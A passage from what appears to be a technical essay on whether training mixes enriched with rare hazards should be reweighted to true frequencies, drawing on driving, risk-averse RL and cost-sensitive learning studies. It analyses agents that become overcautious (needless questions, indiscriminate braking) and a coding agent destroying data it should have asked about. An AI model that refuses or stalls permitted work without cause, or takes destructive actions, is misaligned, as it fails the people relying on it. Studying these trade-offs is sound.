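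Their full method, Sample-Matched PLR (SAMPLR), gives the car that practice without teaching it that ice is common. It builds on a schedule that favours tracks where the agent has high regret, the gap between its score and the best possible one. In the experiment, each track had its own rate of ice, drawn from a distribution averaging about 6%. The car could not see the ice, and it could not brake or accelerate on an icy tile.

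A driver can still learn something from the road so far. If the car has crossed N₊ icy tiles and N₋ dry ones, the chance of ice on the next tile is

(1 + N₊) / (16 + N₊ + N₋)

This is 1/16 at the start. After 20 tiles, 10 of them icy, it is 11/36, or about 31%.

At every step, a second simulator copies the car's exact physical state and redraws the ice on the tiles ahead at these odds. The agent's action then plays out in the copy, and the agent learns from the reward and the next state there. Meanwhile the original drive continues on the track that the schedule picked. The car can therefore spend a lot of time on unusually icy tracks while learning the right odds for the road ahead. In symbols, training maximises

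Σ D(τ) × U(π | τ)

where τ is now the history of a drive so far, D(τ) is how often that history occurs in training, and U(π | τ) is the expected return from there on at true frequencies.

Jiang and colleagues also proved a guarantee that training at true frequencies lacks. Suppose the coding agent ignores an unmistakable warning sign that appears once in 10,000 tasks, and loses 50 each time. Its average shortfall is only 0.005 per task, so a guarantee that it is within 0.01 of the best possible average would allow this failure. Jiang and colleagues' guarantee would rule it out, because it applies the same limit to the histories that arise in each possible environment, including the rarest. The guarantee assumes that the schedule always finds the environments with the highest regret and that learning succeeds in all of them. Real training can only approximate these conditions.

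The next table gives the average scores over ten training runs per method. The tests used Formula 1 circuits, which are longer and more complex than the training tracks.

| Ice on the test track | No schedule | Uncorrected schedule | Naive grounding | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True distribution | 581 | 543 | 618 | 616 |
| 20% | 332 | 323 | 363 | 393 |
| 40% | 95 | 43 | 75 | 195 |
| 60% | −76 | −115 | −79 | −1 |
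| 80% | −131 | −151 | −139 | −111 |

On the true distribution, the two corrected schedules, SAMPLR and naive grounding, score about the same and the uncorrected one scores lowest, so the gain there comes from restoring the frequencies. On icier tracks SAMPLR outscores naive grounding, which suggests that the extra practice on ice helped. At 40% ice it scores 195, against 75 for naive grounding and 43 for the uncorrected schedule, so correction evidently did not take away this agent's ability to handle danger.

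The uncorrected schedule, however, showed the agent less ice than training at true frequencies would have, so it did not fail because of too much ice. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the agent had more regret on dry tracks because those tracks offer higher scores. The experiment therefore shows that a distorted mix can hurt, but not that extra ice produces the overcautious driver described in their introduction. To show that, they would have needed a schedule with extra ice and no correction, which none of the four methods provided.

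### Aggressive drivers at intersections

Self-driving research faces the same problem, because traffic produces so few dangerous events. Liu and Feng (2024) named the problem in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*. Arief, Timmerman and colleagues (2024) came closer to a direct test of correction than the ice experiment did. In *Importance Sampling-Guided Meta-Training for Intelligent Agents in Highly Interactive Environments*, they set out to fix an earlier training method that they thought made cars too sensitive to extreme cases and worse in ordinary traffic.

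A car had to get through a T-intersection or a roundabout among simulated drivers, each with an aggressiveness setting between −1 (most aggressive) and 3 (most polite). The researchers used recordings of German traffic to estimate how common each setting is, and trained four cars. The first trained on an even spread of settings without weights. The second trained on the same spread, with each reward weighted by the setting's natural frequency divided by its training frequency. The third trained only on settings at their natural frequencies. The fourth also used weights, but its mix of settings changed during training. After each round, the researchers looked for the settings that produced the worst tenth of drives and added more of them.

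The table shows the percentage of drives that ended in success, a collision or a timeout. It shows the adaptive mix after three rounds.

| Training | Intersection: success | Collision | Timeout | Roundabout: success | Collision | Timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even spread, no weights | 75 | 23 | 1 | 79 | 15 | 5 |
| Even spread, weights | 85 | 13 | 2 | 75 | 18 | 7 |
| Natural traffic | 82 | 8 | 10 | 80 | 3 | 16 |
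| Adaptive mix, weights | 93 | 3 | 3 | 82 | 8 | 8 |

The first two rows differ only in the weights. Weighting cut collisions from 23% to 13% at intersections and from 33% to 11% in a separate test with an invented traffic distribution, but the weighted car did slightly worse at roundabouts. The adaptive mix had the most successes at both intersections and roundabouts, but the car trained on natural traffic crashed least at roundabouts.

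The uncorrected car had the fewest timeouts and, at intersections, by far the most collisions. An overcautious car would wait too long and time out, so the extreme cases did not teach it to hesitate. It may have collided more because an even spread of drivers contains too many very polite ones as well as too many aggressive ones. A car that has learned to expect others to give way might pull out when it shouldn't.

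Later driving research gives mixed support to the case for correction. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025) uses a training schedule to stop a car from specialising so much in unusual dangers that it fails in normal conditions. *RiskStage* (2026) fine-tuned three driving models on mixes with 0% to 100% dangerous scenarios and found that a higher share did not necessarily make them drive better in simulation.

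Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026) present the strongest contrary evidence in *From Attacks to Curricula*. They trained cars in simulated traffic based on real recordings, used an algorithm to turn some of the other vehicles into attackers, and did not correct for the extra danger. Even so, a car that also trained on attacks had a lower crash rate in normal traffic (16.0%) than one that trained only on the recordings (18.7%). It also completed more of its route, whereas an overcautious car would probably have completed less.

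Mei and colleagues blame overcautious driving on attacks that no driver could escape, because a car that crashes whatever it does can't learn which action was better. They retrained the attacker to leave a way out, which cut the number of inescapable scenarios in their test from 606 to 20. This lowered the crash rate in normal traffic to 14.8%, and choosing scenarios to match the car's current weaknesses lowered it further to 11.8%. The results varied by one to three percentage points between runs, so the smaller improvements are uncertain.

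A car that crashes in one of every six ordinary drives still has basic skills to learn, and almost any practice may help it more than training on the wrong hazard frequencies hurts it. The argument for restoring deployment frequencies is about the best policy for a given mix of drives, so it should matter more as agents approach that policy.

Some training methods keep the bias on purpose. In *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026), an attacker ideally picks each traffic scenario with a probability proportional to its natural probability times e^(−J/τ), where J is the car's return in that scenario and τ is a constant. The return includes the collision penalty, so severity affects both the sampling and the reward. The aim is to withstand the worst plausible traffic rather than to do well on average.

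### When nobody knows the true frequencies

Importance weights need a deployment frequency in the numerator. *Post-Convergence Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer* (2025), on moving robot controllers from simulation to the real world, points out that in practice the real distribution isn't explicitly known, and the simulator's is known only approximately. Deployment frequencies are no easier to find for coding agents, because their developers would have to learn how often a database called "main" is irreplaceable on machines they cannot inspect.

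The error from a wrong guess is easy to calculate. If developers correct the mix using an assumed frequency,

implied penalty = stated penalty × assumed odds of a hazard / true odds of a hazard

For the coding agent, an estimate of the hazard rate that is ten times too high gives an implied penalty of about 500 instead of 50, and one that is ten times too low gives 5. Leaving the training mix uncorrected gives 55,550, because it amounts to assuming that one real task in ten is a hazard. Few people would estimate the rate to be that high, so a rough guess will usually bring the implied penalty closer to the stated one.

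Underestimating the frequency does more harm than overestimating it. With an estimate of 500, the agent asks some needless questions, but with an estimate of 5, it wipes databases it should have asked about. Developers can protect against this by estimating on the high side, although the estimated frequency would then partly reflect severity.

Data can narrow the range. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, a million logged tasks would contain about 100 hazards. That is enough to estimate the rate to within about 10%, if someone could recognise all the hazards in the logs. Jiang and colleagues note that developers can also estimate the frequencies from samples that arrive during training. Neither approach helps with a hazard that has never occurred, or with an attacker who creates hazards on purpose.

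### When the weights are too small

Full correction can also cancel much of the benefit of the extra hazards. In the enriched run, the 5,000 hazards are weighted to count as only five. The extra samples make the training signal from hazards less noisy but no stronger, so an agent that needs many strong updates to learn a new habit, such as listing a database's contents before wiping it, may never learn it.

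Some weights are far smaller. In the test with invented traffic, Arief and colleagues set the average driver at 1.5, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The formula for that bell curve gives a drive among average drivers a weight of about 3.2 and one among the most aggressive drivers a weight of about 0.00001. The car trained with these weights still crashed a third as often as the one trained without them, though it can hardly have learned much from the most aggressive drivers.

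Long episodes add another difficulty if the simulator changes the odds at every step, because the episode's weight is then the product of all the steps' weights. Twenty steps with a weight of 0.5 each give the episode a weight of about one in a million. Frank and colleagues warned that such products can make learning very noisy. Developers avoid this problem if they change only the starting situations. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) makes this distinction in testing robots, one of which failed in only about 3.6 of every 10,000 runs. A test that oversamples dangerous starting states needs one weight per run, while a test that intervenes throughout needs the product of the steps' weights. The coding agent's enriched mix changes only which task the agent gets, so one weight is enough.

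Developers can also enrich less extreme events. University of Michigan Engineering (2026) reports that a vehicle's safety performance improved by 90% when training made better use of near misses alongside crashes. Near misses are more common than crashes, so they need less enrichment, and their weights would be larger.

A more general remedy follows from Jiang and colleagues' condition. Since the best policy depends only on the odds of a hazard given the agent's observations, developers can correct within each cue and leave the frequency of the cue itself alone. The weight is then

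deployment probability of the situation, given the cue / training probability of the situation, given the cue

For the enriched mix, this gives:

| Cue | Usual weight on a hazard | Weight within the cue |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Database called "main" | 0.001 | 0.0019 |
| 1,000 times more common in hazards | 0.001 | 0.092 |
| Occurs only in hazards | 0.001 | 1 |

Hazards that the agent can recognise keep their full influence, so the agent gets all the benefit of the extra practice. The weights stay small only where a hazard is unlikely given what the agent can see. However, developers must know which observations look alike to the agent, and how likely each is in hazards and in harmless situations.

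SAMPLR avoids small weights because every step in the copied simulator gets full weight. It needs a simulator that can return to an exact state, which is feasible for a coding agent in a sandbox. But the agent learns whether the database mattered only after running the command. If developers resampled that outcome at its true probability, running the command on "main" would destroy something valuable about once in 1,000 attempts, and the training signal would be as noisy as before.

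Developers who know the odds could apply the average penalty every time instead of drawing the outcome at random. The penalty for running the command on "main" would then be 51 × 0.001, or about 0.05, and the penalty for asking would be 1. Every episode with that name would teach the agent that running the command is better than asking.

Average penalties would also solve a problem with group normalisation, which, after full correction, teaches the agent to run the command even when the true odds of a hazard are 1 to 10. If running always carries the average penalty of 4.6 and asking carries a penalty of 1, asking scores higher in every group that contains both actions. The average is harder to calculate in longer tasks because it includes everything that happens after the command. Developers would have to simulate both the case where the data mattered and the case where it didn't.

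## What is the case for keeping the bias toward hazards?

Using importance weights to correct a training mix makes sense if developers know how common hazards are, the reward reflects how bad they are, the average return is the right thing to maximise, and the model can still learn rare cases after the weights reduce their influence. Any of these assumptions can fail, and the extra hazards may then have benefits that the weights would undo.

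### No fixed frequency to restore

An estimate of the hazard rate can be wrong by a factor of ten and still be better than no correction. But some rates are hard to estimate even that accurately, because the records leave out the hazards. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) points out that the people who record driving data resolve most conflicts before they escalate. Similarly, in software, an engineer who notices that a script points at the live database cancels it, and the log records the cancellation but not the hazard.

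Hazard rates also change. A firm might let a coding agent work only on test databases at first, then give it access to live ones after a few good months. The rate could rise a hundredfold without any change in the agent.

When an attacker is involved, there may be no fixed hazard rate to estimate. If the agent has learned that a database with "scratch" in its name is safe to wipe, anyone who can rename a database can get it wiped. How often wiping such a database does harm then depends on how the agent responds to the name, so a frequency measured before release is a poor guide to the frequency afterwards.

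Decision theory has rules that need no frequency. One of them, minimax regret, picks the policy whose worst-case regret is smallest. The coding agent's regret, measured against the best action in each situation, is:

| | Harmless situation | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Run the command | 0 | 50 |
| Ask first | 1 | 0 |

If the agent sees no cue and asks with probability a, its average regret is a in harmless situations and 50(1 − a) in hazards. The larger of these two numbers is smallest when they are equal, at a = 50/51. An agent that asks at this rate, about 98% of the time, has an average regret of about 0.98 whatever the hazard rate is.

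The same calculation gives the training mix an opponent would choose to maximize the agent's regret. If hazards make up a share h of the mix, the agent's average regret is 50h if it always runs the command and 1 − h if it always asks. The opponent maximizes the smaller of the two by setting h to 1/51, or about 2%. A team with no idea of the hazard rate therefore has a reason to enrich the mix with hazards that doesn't depend on how often they occur in deployment.

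This supports less enrichment than the 10% in the coding agent's mix, and the opponent's share of hazards falls as the stated penalty rises. With a penalty of 5,000, the share would be one in 5,001, because each hazard already counts for so much. Minimax regret therefore doesn't support combining a severe penalty with a heavily enriched mix. By its standard, though, doing so does little harm, since an agent that asks every time has a worst-case regret of 1, barely more than 0.98.

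The rule also assumes that the team knows very little about the hazard rate. If the team can rule out rates above 1 in 51, running the command has lower regret than asking at every remaining rate, and there is no longer a case for asking without a cue. For a database called "main", whose odds of being irreplaceable are ten times the overall odds, the team would have to rule out overall odds above 1 in 500. The team can often use logs to establish a bound like that for accidents, but not for attacks.

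Worst-group training applies similar reasoning to groups of examples. It minimises the average loss of whichever group is doing worst, usually by giving a group more weight while its loss is the highest. The choice of loss matters a lot. In the coding agent's original table of costs, hazards cost at least 1 whatever the agent does, and harmless situations never cost more than 1. Hazards are always the worst group or tied for it, so training would shift weight onto them until the agent asked about everything. Subtracting each group's best achievable cost first turns the costs into regrets and restores the 2% mix. In driving, the same subtraction removes the weight from crashes that no driver could have avoided, because their regret is zero.

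Sagawa, Koh and colleagues tested worst-group training on large neural networks in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2020). The method failed when the networks fitted every training example, since no group then had any loss left to reduce. It worked well once they penalised large parameters more strongly or stopped training early. A developer who uses this method because the real frequencies are unknown therefore still has to deal with the problem Byrd and Lipton found, that weights lose their effect as training continues.

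### Severity missing from the reward

Many rewards have a floor, and the worst accident scores no lower than a minor one. *World Engine* (2026), a method for training self-driving cars on reconstructed dangers, scores driving as

reward = collision × road × (5 × progress + 5 × margin + 2 × comfort) / 12

where every term lies between 0 and 1. The collision term drops to 0 if the car causes a crash with a moving road user, and the road term drops to 0 if the car leaves the drivable area. The margin term is 1 if the car stays more than a second away from any predicted collision.

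Knox and colleagues' test shows how mild the penalty for crashing is. A car parked in a safe place makes no progress and scores 7/12, or 0.58. A perfect drive scores 1 and a crash scores 0. When whole drives are scored this way, a car that otherwise drives perfectly averages more than a parked car as long as it crashes in fewer than 5 of 12 drives. Developers who use such a reward and also add dangerous scenes are hardly counting danger twice. In the production version of *World Engine*, one training clip in six was generated.

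Coding rewards can leave out even more. A test suite runs when the task ends, so the score doesn't include a loss that someone discovers a month later. Ratings from the user who gave the instruction may not reflect harm to the customers whose records were in the database. A defender of enrichment can argue that the reward covers only part of what matters, and that developers account for some of the rest by adding hazards to the training mix.

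Oversampling rare hazards works only if the reward penalizes the harm at least a little, because extra cases can't increase the effect of a penalty of zero. If leaking a stranger's data carries no penalty and asking carries a penalty of 1, a thousand extra cases will only reinforce leaking.

More samples also don't help the agent choose between harms in the same situation. A car that must hit a cyclist or a lorry scores 0 either way under the *World Engine* formula, however many times it trains on the case. It can learn which is worse only if the reward scores the two outcomes differently.

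A floor need not limit the stated penalty either, since only the ratio between the penalties matters. In a reward that runs from −1 to 0, a team can score a wiped database at −1 and a question at about −0.0002, for a stated penalty of roughly 5,000. However, a difference of 0.0002 is easily lost in the noise of an ordinary batch, so the agent may take a very long time to learn that questions are penalised at all. Combining a moderate ratio with some enrichment may make training easier, provided that someone records how much of the severity each one accounts for. With group normalisation, the team may have little choice but to use enrichment, because only the mix affects the outcome for an ambiguous cue.

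### Aversion to the worst outcomes

A team may know how often each hazard occurs and specify its harm correctly, and still not want to maximise the average return. It may prefer an agent that does slightly worse in most episodes but never has a terrible one. The usual way to formalise this preference is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average return over the worst fraction of episodes, such as the worst 5%. This fraction is the risk level α. At α = 100%, CVaR is the ordinary average, and as α approaches zero, it approaches the worst possible outcome.

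CVaR has a second definition, its dual form, which connects it to oversampling. Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, put it in terms of costs. For returns it reads

CVaR(α) = minimum over w of Σ P(τ) · w(τ) · R(τ)

with every w(τ) between 0 and 1/α, and Σ P(τ) · w(τ) = 1. Here w is a reweighting of the episodes. An opponent picks the one that makes the agent look worst, but can't make any episode more than 1/α times as common as it really is. The opponent's best choice is to multiply the worst fraction α by 1/α and drop everything else, which leaves the mean of the worst outcomes.

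Enrichment is a reweighting of this kind. The coding agent's mix makes hazards 1,000 times as common, so it stays within the cap of 1/α if the risk level α is at most 0.001. A team that trains on this mix without correcting for the enrichment is therefore acting roughly as if it cared only about the worst 0.1% of episodes.

The next table shows how close the two are. It gives average costs for three policies, so lower is better.

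| Policy | Real use | Enriched mix | Worst 0.1% of real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always run the command | 0.005 | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| Ask only about "main" | 0.053 | 2.6 | 3.5 |
| Always ask | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Asking every time is best under both the enriched mix and CVaR, while never asking is best under ordinary averaging. The enriched figure can't exceed the CVaR figure, because enrichment is one of the reweightings the opponent can choose.

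The two objectives differ in the middle row. Harmless databases called "main" appear in about 5% of real tasks, and asking about them adds only 0.045 to the cost on the enriched mix. Under CVaR, those questions make up nearly all of the worst 0.1% of tasks. Once the agent asks in more than 0.1% of tasks, further questions don't raise its CVaR. An agent that never wipes anything has the same CVaR whether it asks in one task in 500 or in all of them. Enrichment still penalizes needless questions somewhat, so it may be the better objective for an agent that people have to work with. Researchers also combine the average with CVaR, which has a similar effect.

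In tasks with many steps, the cap applies to the whole episode. Chow and colleagues proved that CVaR at level 1/η equals the expected cost when an opponent can change the odds at each step, as long as those changes multiply to no more than η over any episode. If η is 1,000, the opponent could make bad luck ten times as likely at three steps, or 1,000 times as likely at one.

Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, note that such reweighting affects only events with some chance of occurring. Other researchers had found that a planning method Chow and colleagues built on the dual form can return the wrong policy. Godbout and Durand explain why, and prove that under this approach no single policy can be best at all risk levels. They recommend training a separate policy for each risk level of interest. A team that wants this kind of caution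 should therefore choose its risk level, α, before training. Most teams don't make that choice when they pick a hazard rate.

Even a risk-averse team may have reasons to correct its samples. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) separates how often an agent practises in bad conditions from how much those conditions should count in training. Its method learns which conditions lead to the worst episodes and samples them more often. It then applies importance weights to undo the oversampling and trains on the worst fraction α of the corrected distribution.

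The standard method trains only on the worst episodes of each batch, so it may never learn from the good ones, a problem called blindness to success. In one experiment, an agent had to reach a target in a maze. It gained 16 points for reaching the target and lost one point for each step. A short path led through a zone that had a guard in 20% of episodes, and the guard took away a random number of points, averaging 32. The short path was better on average, but a longer one was better for the worst 5% of outcomes. During training, the standard method took the long path in up to half of its episodes, but it learned nothing from them because none were in the worst 5%.

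Greenberg and colleagues started training at a risk level of 100% and gradually lowered it to 5%, while oversampling costly guards. The agent trained this way learned the long path. With only the gradual schedule, the agent learned the short path, and with only the oversampling, it failed as it had under the standard method. Once the agent avoided the guard, the fee stopped affecting its results and the sampler gradually returned to the original conditions by itself, whereas a fixed share of hazards would not adjust.

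Their second test was a driving game in which the agent followed an erratic car for 30 seconds. At each of 20 moments, the car had a 0.002 probability of making an emergency stop, so about one episode in 25 contained one. At a risk level of 1%, their method cut the CVaR cost by 28% compared with the alternatives. The agent trained with it kept a larger distance from the car and avoided the rare crashes that occurred with an agent trained for average performance. The standard risk-averse method did worse than that ordinary agent, even on CVaR.

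In a third test, an agent rented servers to handle requests that occasionally surged. The standard risk-averse agent kept eight servers running at all times, while the paper's agent kept five and added more when a surge came. Running eight servers at all times is like a coding agent asking needless questions because it has learned only from its worst episodes.

Greenberg and colleagues kept all weights between 1/5 and 5 for numerical stability, so anything oversampled more than fivefold is only partly corrected. Under the same limits, the coding agent's hazards would have a weight of 0.2 instead of 0.001. The implied penalty for an agent that maximises the average would be about 10,000, so the limits would also make the agent much more cautious.

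Risk aversion can itself count danger twice, because the stated penalty may already include the team's dread of a catastrophe. Suppose a team estimates the loss of work from a wiped database at about 50 but sets the penalty at 5,000 because it dreads that outcome. If it then trains for the worst 0.1% of outcomes, it counts the dread again, and an agent without cues will ask unless hazards are rarer than about 1 in 5 million.

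The case for risk aversion also depends on who bears the risk. A developer whose agent handles ten million tasks will see about 1,000 hazards, give or take roughly 30, and can budget for them almost as a running cost. A user who loses the only copy of their records can't offset that loss with other users' successful tasks. So the case rests mostly on the harm to individual users, or on failures that would hit many of them at once, such as an update that makes every copy of the agent misread the same cue.

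### Common cases that crowd out rare ones

If nearly all of its training examples are routine, a model with limited capacity or training time may keep improving on those and stay poor at handling rare hazards. The best policy for the frequencies found in deployment might handle both well, but training at those frequencies won't necessarily find it.

In *Embedding Synthetic Off-Policy Experience for Autonomous Driving via Zero-Shot Curricula*, Bronstein, Srinivasan and colleagues (2022) showed this at the self-driving company Waymo. They split over 14,000 hours of driving into more than 5 million ten-second segments. In a random sample, about half of the segments had no other moving road user. They trained a separate model to predict how likely a segment was to end in a collision or near miss in simulation, then sorted the segments into ten equal groups by predicted difficulty.

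Their driving agent learned mostly by imitating recorded expert drivers. The table gives its failures on 20,000 segments drawn at their natural frequencies. "Any failure" also includes leaving the road or the planned route.

| Training data | Collisions | Any failure |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 1.46% | 3.33% |
| A random tenth | 1.50% | 3.28% |
| The easiest tenth | 4.15% | 5.91% |
| The hardest tenth | 1.23% | 3.10% |
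| A tenth, shifting gradually towards harder segments | 1.25% | 2.92% |

Agents trained on the gradual schedule had about 15% fewer collisions than agents trained on all the data, while using only 10% of it. The test used natural frequencies, so the extra difficulty helped in ordinary traffic too. But on easier segments, agents trained mainly on the hardest ones did no better than agents trained on a random tenth of the data, and sometimes did worse, because they had seen too few easy segments in training.

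An appendix reports a direct test of correcting the bias with importance weights. The sampler favoured whichever groups the agent found hardest, and in its stronger setting drew at least 75% of its segments from the top group. The researchers then varied the exponent on the weights.

| Correction | Collisions | Any failure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.06% | 2.88% |
| Exponent of 0.5 | 1.47% | 3.36% |
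| Full | 1.99% | 3.93% |

This is about the clearest evidence in driving research for leaving a mix uncorrected. With full correction, the agent crashed almost twice as often as with none. The fully corrected agent also crashed more than the agent trained on a random tenth, although the two nominally had the same objective. Uneven weights probably explain this second difference. Segments from the hardest group had at most about an eighth of their normal influence, while segments from the easier groups appeared rarely but counted for several times their normal weight.

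A milder sampler gave the same order, and collisions rose from 1.32% without correction to 1.63% with full correction. Allowing the corrected version a little extra weight on the groups with the highest losses, a form of worst-group training, lowered the collision rate to 1.16%, but the largest allowance left it at 1.65%.

Imitation learning has no explicit penalty for harm that oversampling could double, though. The agent's loss measured how far it strayed from the experts, so a small steering error on an empty road could count as much as one beside a cyclist. Adding hard segments gave errors in those situations more weight. The results therefore support oversampling when the objective ignores harm, but they don't show what would happen if the reward already accounted for the full harm of a collision.

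Later work on reinforcement learning has also found gains. Guillen-Perez (2025), in *Mining the Long Tail*, trained driving agents on over 100,000 recorded scenes and compared several ways of favouring the informative ones. The best method favoured situations where five simpler models disagreed about what to do. It cut the collision rate on 1,000 new scenes from 16.0% to 5.5%.

*World Engine* applied the idea to a production car. It runs a driving model through recorded traffic, finds the scenes where the model crashes or leaves the road, and rebuilds them as simulations in which other road users behave in varied ways. Reinforcement learning then trains the model on a mix of these simulations and ordinary driving, with a penalty for drifting from the original model. The training weights drives by a quality score rather than by how often they occur on the road.

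The car survived for four seconds in 88.9% of 288 scenes chosen because earlier models tended to fail in them, up from 73.7%. Its score on common scenes also rose, from 85.6 to 89.0. More training on common scenes alone lowered survival in the rare scenes to 69.6%, as one would expect if routine cases crowd out rare ones.

Training on fixed replays of generated dangers appears to have made the car overcautious. Survival rose to 87.2%, but the car's progress score fell from 46.7 to 32.5 and its score on common scenes fell to 82.6. When the simulations reacted to the car instead, survival was slightly higher still and the progress score was 47.7. The realism of the hazards seems to have mattered at least as much as their number.

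Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), who built *World Engine*, argue on its project page that more data dilutes the dangerous moments. The page also reports a 45.5% cut in the collision rate, but in the paper that figure covers only collisions with cars cutting in, across 643 simulated cases. In almost 11,000 common cases, the production model had 13.2% fewer collisions with moving objects and 20% fewer with stationary ones. The claim that the method is worth 14 times more data rests on extrapolating a curve well past the largest dataset they tried, and the figure in the paper's discussion is about ten. On 200 kilometres of real roads, the new model needed no interventions and the old one needed one, which is too few interventions to compare the models.

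*World Engine* didn't correct the generated hazards back to their real frequencies, so it can't show whether correction would have helped or hurt. But it does show that a driving model can train on many extra hazards and still improve in ordinary traffic. The production model had already learned from 80,000 hours of driving and had a smaller share of failures to fix than the research version, which had 58 million parameters. The production model still improved, so the benefit isn't limited to very small models.

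The survey *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026) warns that generated data can harm calibration or bias a car's planning unless developers filter it and test the result in interactive simulation. Steering the generation toward danger may also produce many versions of the same few accidents.

*A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (Luo, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) provides an example of the bias. The researchers added a parked vehicle to the roadside in reconstructed street scenes, with a pedestrian stepping out from behind it. They paired each scene with a harmless version that had the same vehicle but no pedestrian. A parked vehicle is an ambiguous cue, and in this training data it hid a pedestrian about half the time, far more often than on real streets.

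After five rounds of training, one of the researchers' models avoided a collision in 76.5% of the critical tests, up from 39.0%, and braked unnecessarily in no more than 1.3% of the harmless twins. When they left the twins out of training, the collision-free rate rose to 94.4%. They traced the apparent gain to indiscriminate braking, so a team that tested only on hazards would have chosen the worse model.

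The harmless twins worked even though pedestrians remained far too common. The training examples came from a rule-based expert that slowed down before every parked vehicle and braked hard only after a pedestrian appeared. Its actions never depended on anything the car couldn't see, so a model could copy it without learning how often pedestrians hide. A coding agent trained on rewards has no expert to copy and must learn the odds of a hidden hazard itself. Harmless twins would help it tell situations apart, but in its training, each ambiguous name would still hide a hazard half the time.

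### People looking for rare targets

People who look for rare dangers also need reminders of them. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner reported that volunteers looking for tools in cluttered images missed 7% of them when half of the images contained a tool, and 30% when only 1% of the images did.

Wolfe and colleagues followed this up in 2007 with simulated luggage X-rays, in *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks*. In signal detection terms, rarity raised the volunteers' cutoff for answering "target" but left their ability to tell weapons from harmless objects about the same. Several attempts to lower the cutoff failed, but a short burst of trials with frequent targets and full feedback worked. The volunteers then kept a better cutoff through a long stretch of rare targets without feedback.

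The bursts showed screeners extra weapons, with no correction for how rare real ones are, in order to bias them toward reporting weapons. Telling screeners to discount the practice weapons would defeat that purpose. But the experiments don't establish how many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid one missed weapon. Someone still has to judge how bad each error is. An airport can't directly change how its screeners feel about missing a weapon, so it has to influence them through what they see. Developers can change an agent's reward directly, so they have less need for the bias.

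The volunteers also kept adapting to the images in front of them, while a model with fixed weights keeps its cutoff after release. An agent that continues to train on its own daily work is more like the volunteers. It would gradually learn from thousands of uneventful clean-ups to stop asking, and its developers might need to stage regular bursts of hazards to maintain its original cutoff.

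## Can costs be applied after training instead?

Developers who restore real frequencies and developers who keep the extra hazards both build the cost of harm into training. They could instead train a model to estimate the probability of a hazard, then write a separate rule that weighs this probability against the costs. For the coding agent, where asking costs 1, the rule would be to ask whenever the odds of a hazard exceed 1 divided by the penalty for harm. Developers could then make the agent more cautious by raising the penalty in the rule, without retraining.

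### Elkan's advice

Elkan recommended learning from the data as they are, then using the resulting probabilities to calculate the best decision. This advice appeared in the same 2001 paper that explained how to match a training mix to a set of costs. Rebalancing seemed unlikely to help, because it hardly affected what the standard methods of the time learned. In a Bayesian classifier, it changes only the base rates. A decision tree grows by repeatedly splitting the examples on whichever feature leaves the purest groups. Elkan proved that, under one measure of purity, the choice of feature doesn't depend on the mix. Other measures are similar enough that the mix usually makes little difference.

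Pruning is the exception, because when one category is rare, a standard algorithm often cuts the tree back to a single node that labels everything as the common category. Elkan's remedy was to skip pruning and smooth the probability estimates. If a branch of the tree holds 20 harmless cases and no hazards, the raw estimate of a hazard's probability is zero, so no penalty, however large, would make an agent ask. Smoothing adds one imaginary case of each kind, which raises the estimate to 1 in 22.

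Applying costs after training also suits decisions with varying stakes. In Elkan's credit-card example, refusing a payment gains the bank $20 if the payment is fraudulent and loses $20 if it is legitimate. Approving it loses the whole amount if it is fraudulent and earns 2% of the amount if it is legitimate. The bank should therefore refuse a $100 payment if the chance of fraud is above about 15%, and a $1,000 payment if it is above about 4%. Raising the share of fraud in the training mix would build in one threshold for all payments. Similarly, two firms could use the same coding agent model with different penalties, such as 50 for a firm with nightly backups and 55,550 for a firm with a single copy of its records.

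### Choosing and learning

Elkan's doubts were about Bayesian classifiers and decision trees. *Misaligned by Design*, by the economists Autor, Caplin, Martin and Marx, makes the stronger claim that building costs into the training of neural networks can make their predictions worse, even by a measure that includes those costs.

They treat a classifier as if it did two jobs. Learning means working out how likely each category is, for example how likely it is that a chest X-ray shows pneumonia. Choosing means turning those probabilities into an output. Suppose missing a case of pneumonia is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, so the developers multiply the loss on pneumonia cases by 99. If q is the probability of each category given what the network has learned, and w is the weight on that category, the output that minimises the weighted loss is

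output for category y = w_y × q_y / Σ (w × q)

where the sum runs over all categories. With two categories, this gives:

| Probability of pneumonia | Best output, equal weights | Best output, 99-to-1 weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 50% |
| 10% | 10% | 92% |
| 50% | 50% | 99% |
| 90% | 90% | 99.9% |

With these costs, a doctor should act on any probability above 1%, and the network's output exceeds one half in those same cases, so the weights lead to the right choice. But the outputs for patients with probabilities of 10% and 90% are close together, so telling such patients apart reduces the training loss only slightly.

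Suppose each X-ray in a group has a 50% chance of showing pneumonia, and the network could learn a feature that splits the group into equal halves with chances of 10% and 90%. Learning the feature lowers the average loss by about 0.18 if both weights are 0.5, but only by about 0.009 if the weights are 0.99 for pneumonia and 0.01 for no pneumonia. Making both weights larger wouldn't help, because developers would have to lower the learning rate to compensate. If all the weight were on pneumonia, the best output would be 100% for every patient, so learning the feature wouldn't lower the loss at all.

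This argument has a gap, because a doctor with these costs would treat a patient with a 10% chance of pneumonia the same way as one with a 90% chance, so the doctor also gains little from telling them apart. The weighted loss still rewards learning close to 1%, where the decision changes, and Autor and colleagues acknowledge that weights increase the reward for learning at extreme probabilities. If training always found the best possible network, it would be best to train on the weighted loss, since that is the measure of success. Unweighted training can do better only if networks that improve in small steps pick up features that help near 1% while they learn to separate 10% from 90%, and only experiments can show whether this happens.

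### X-rays, cats and maple trees

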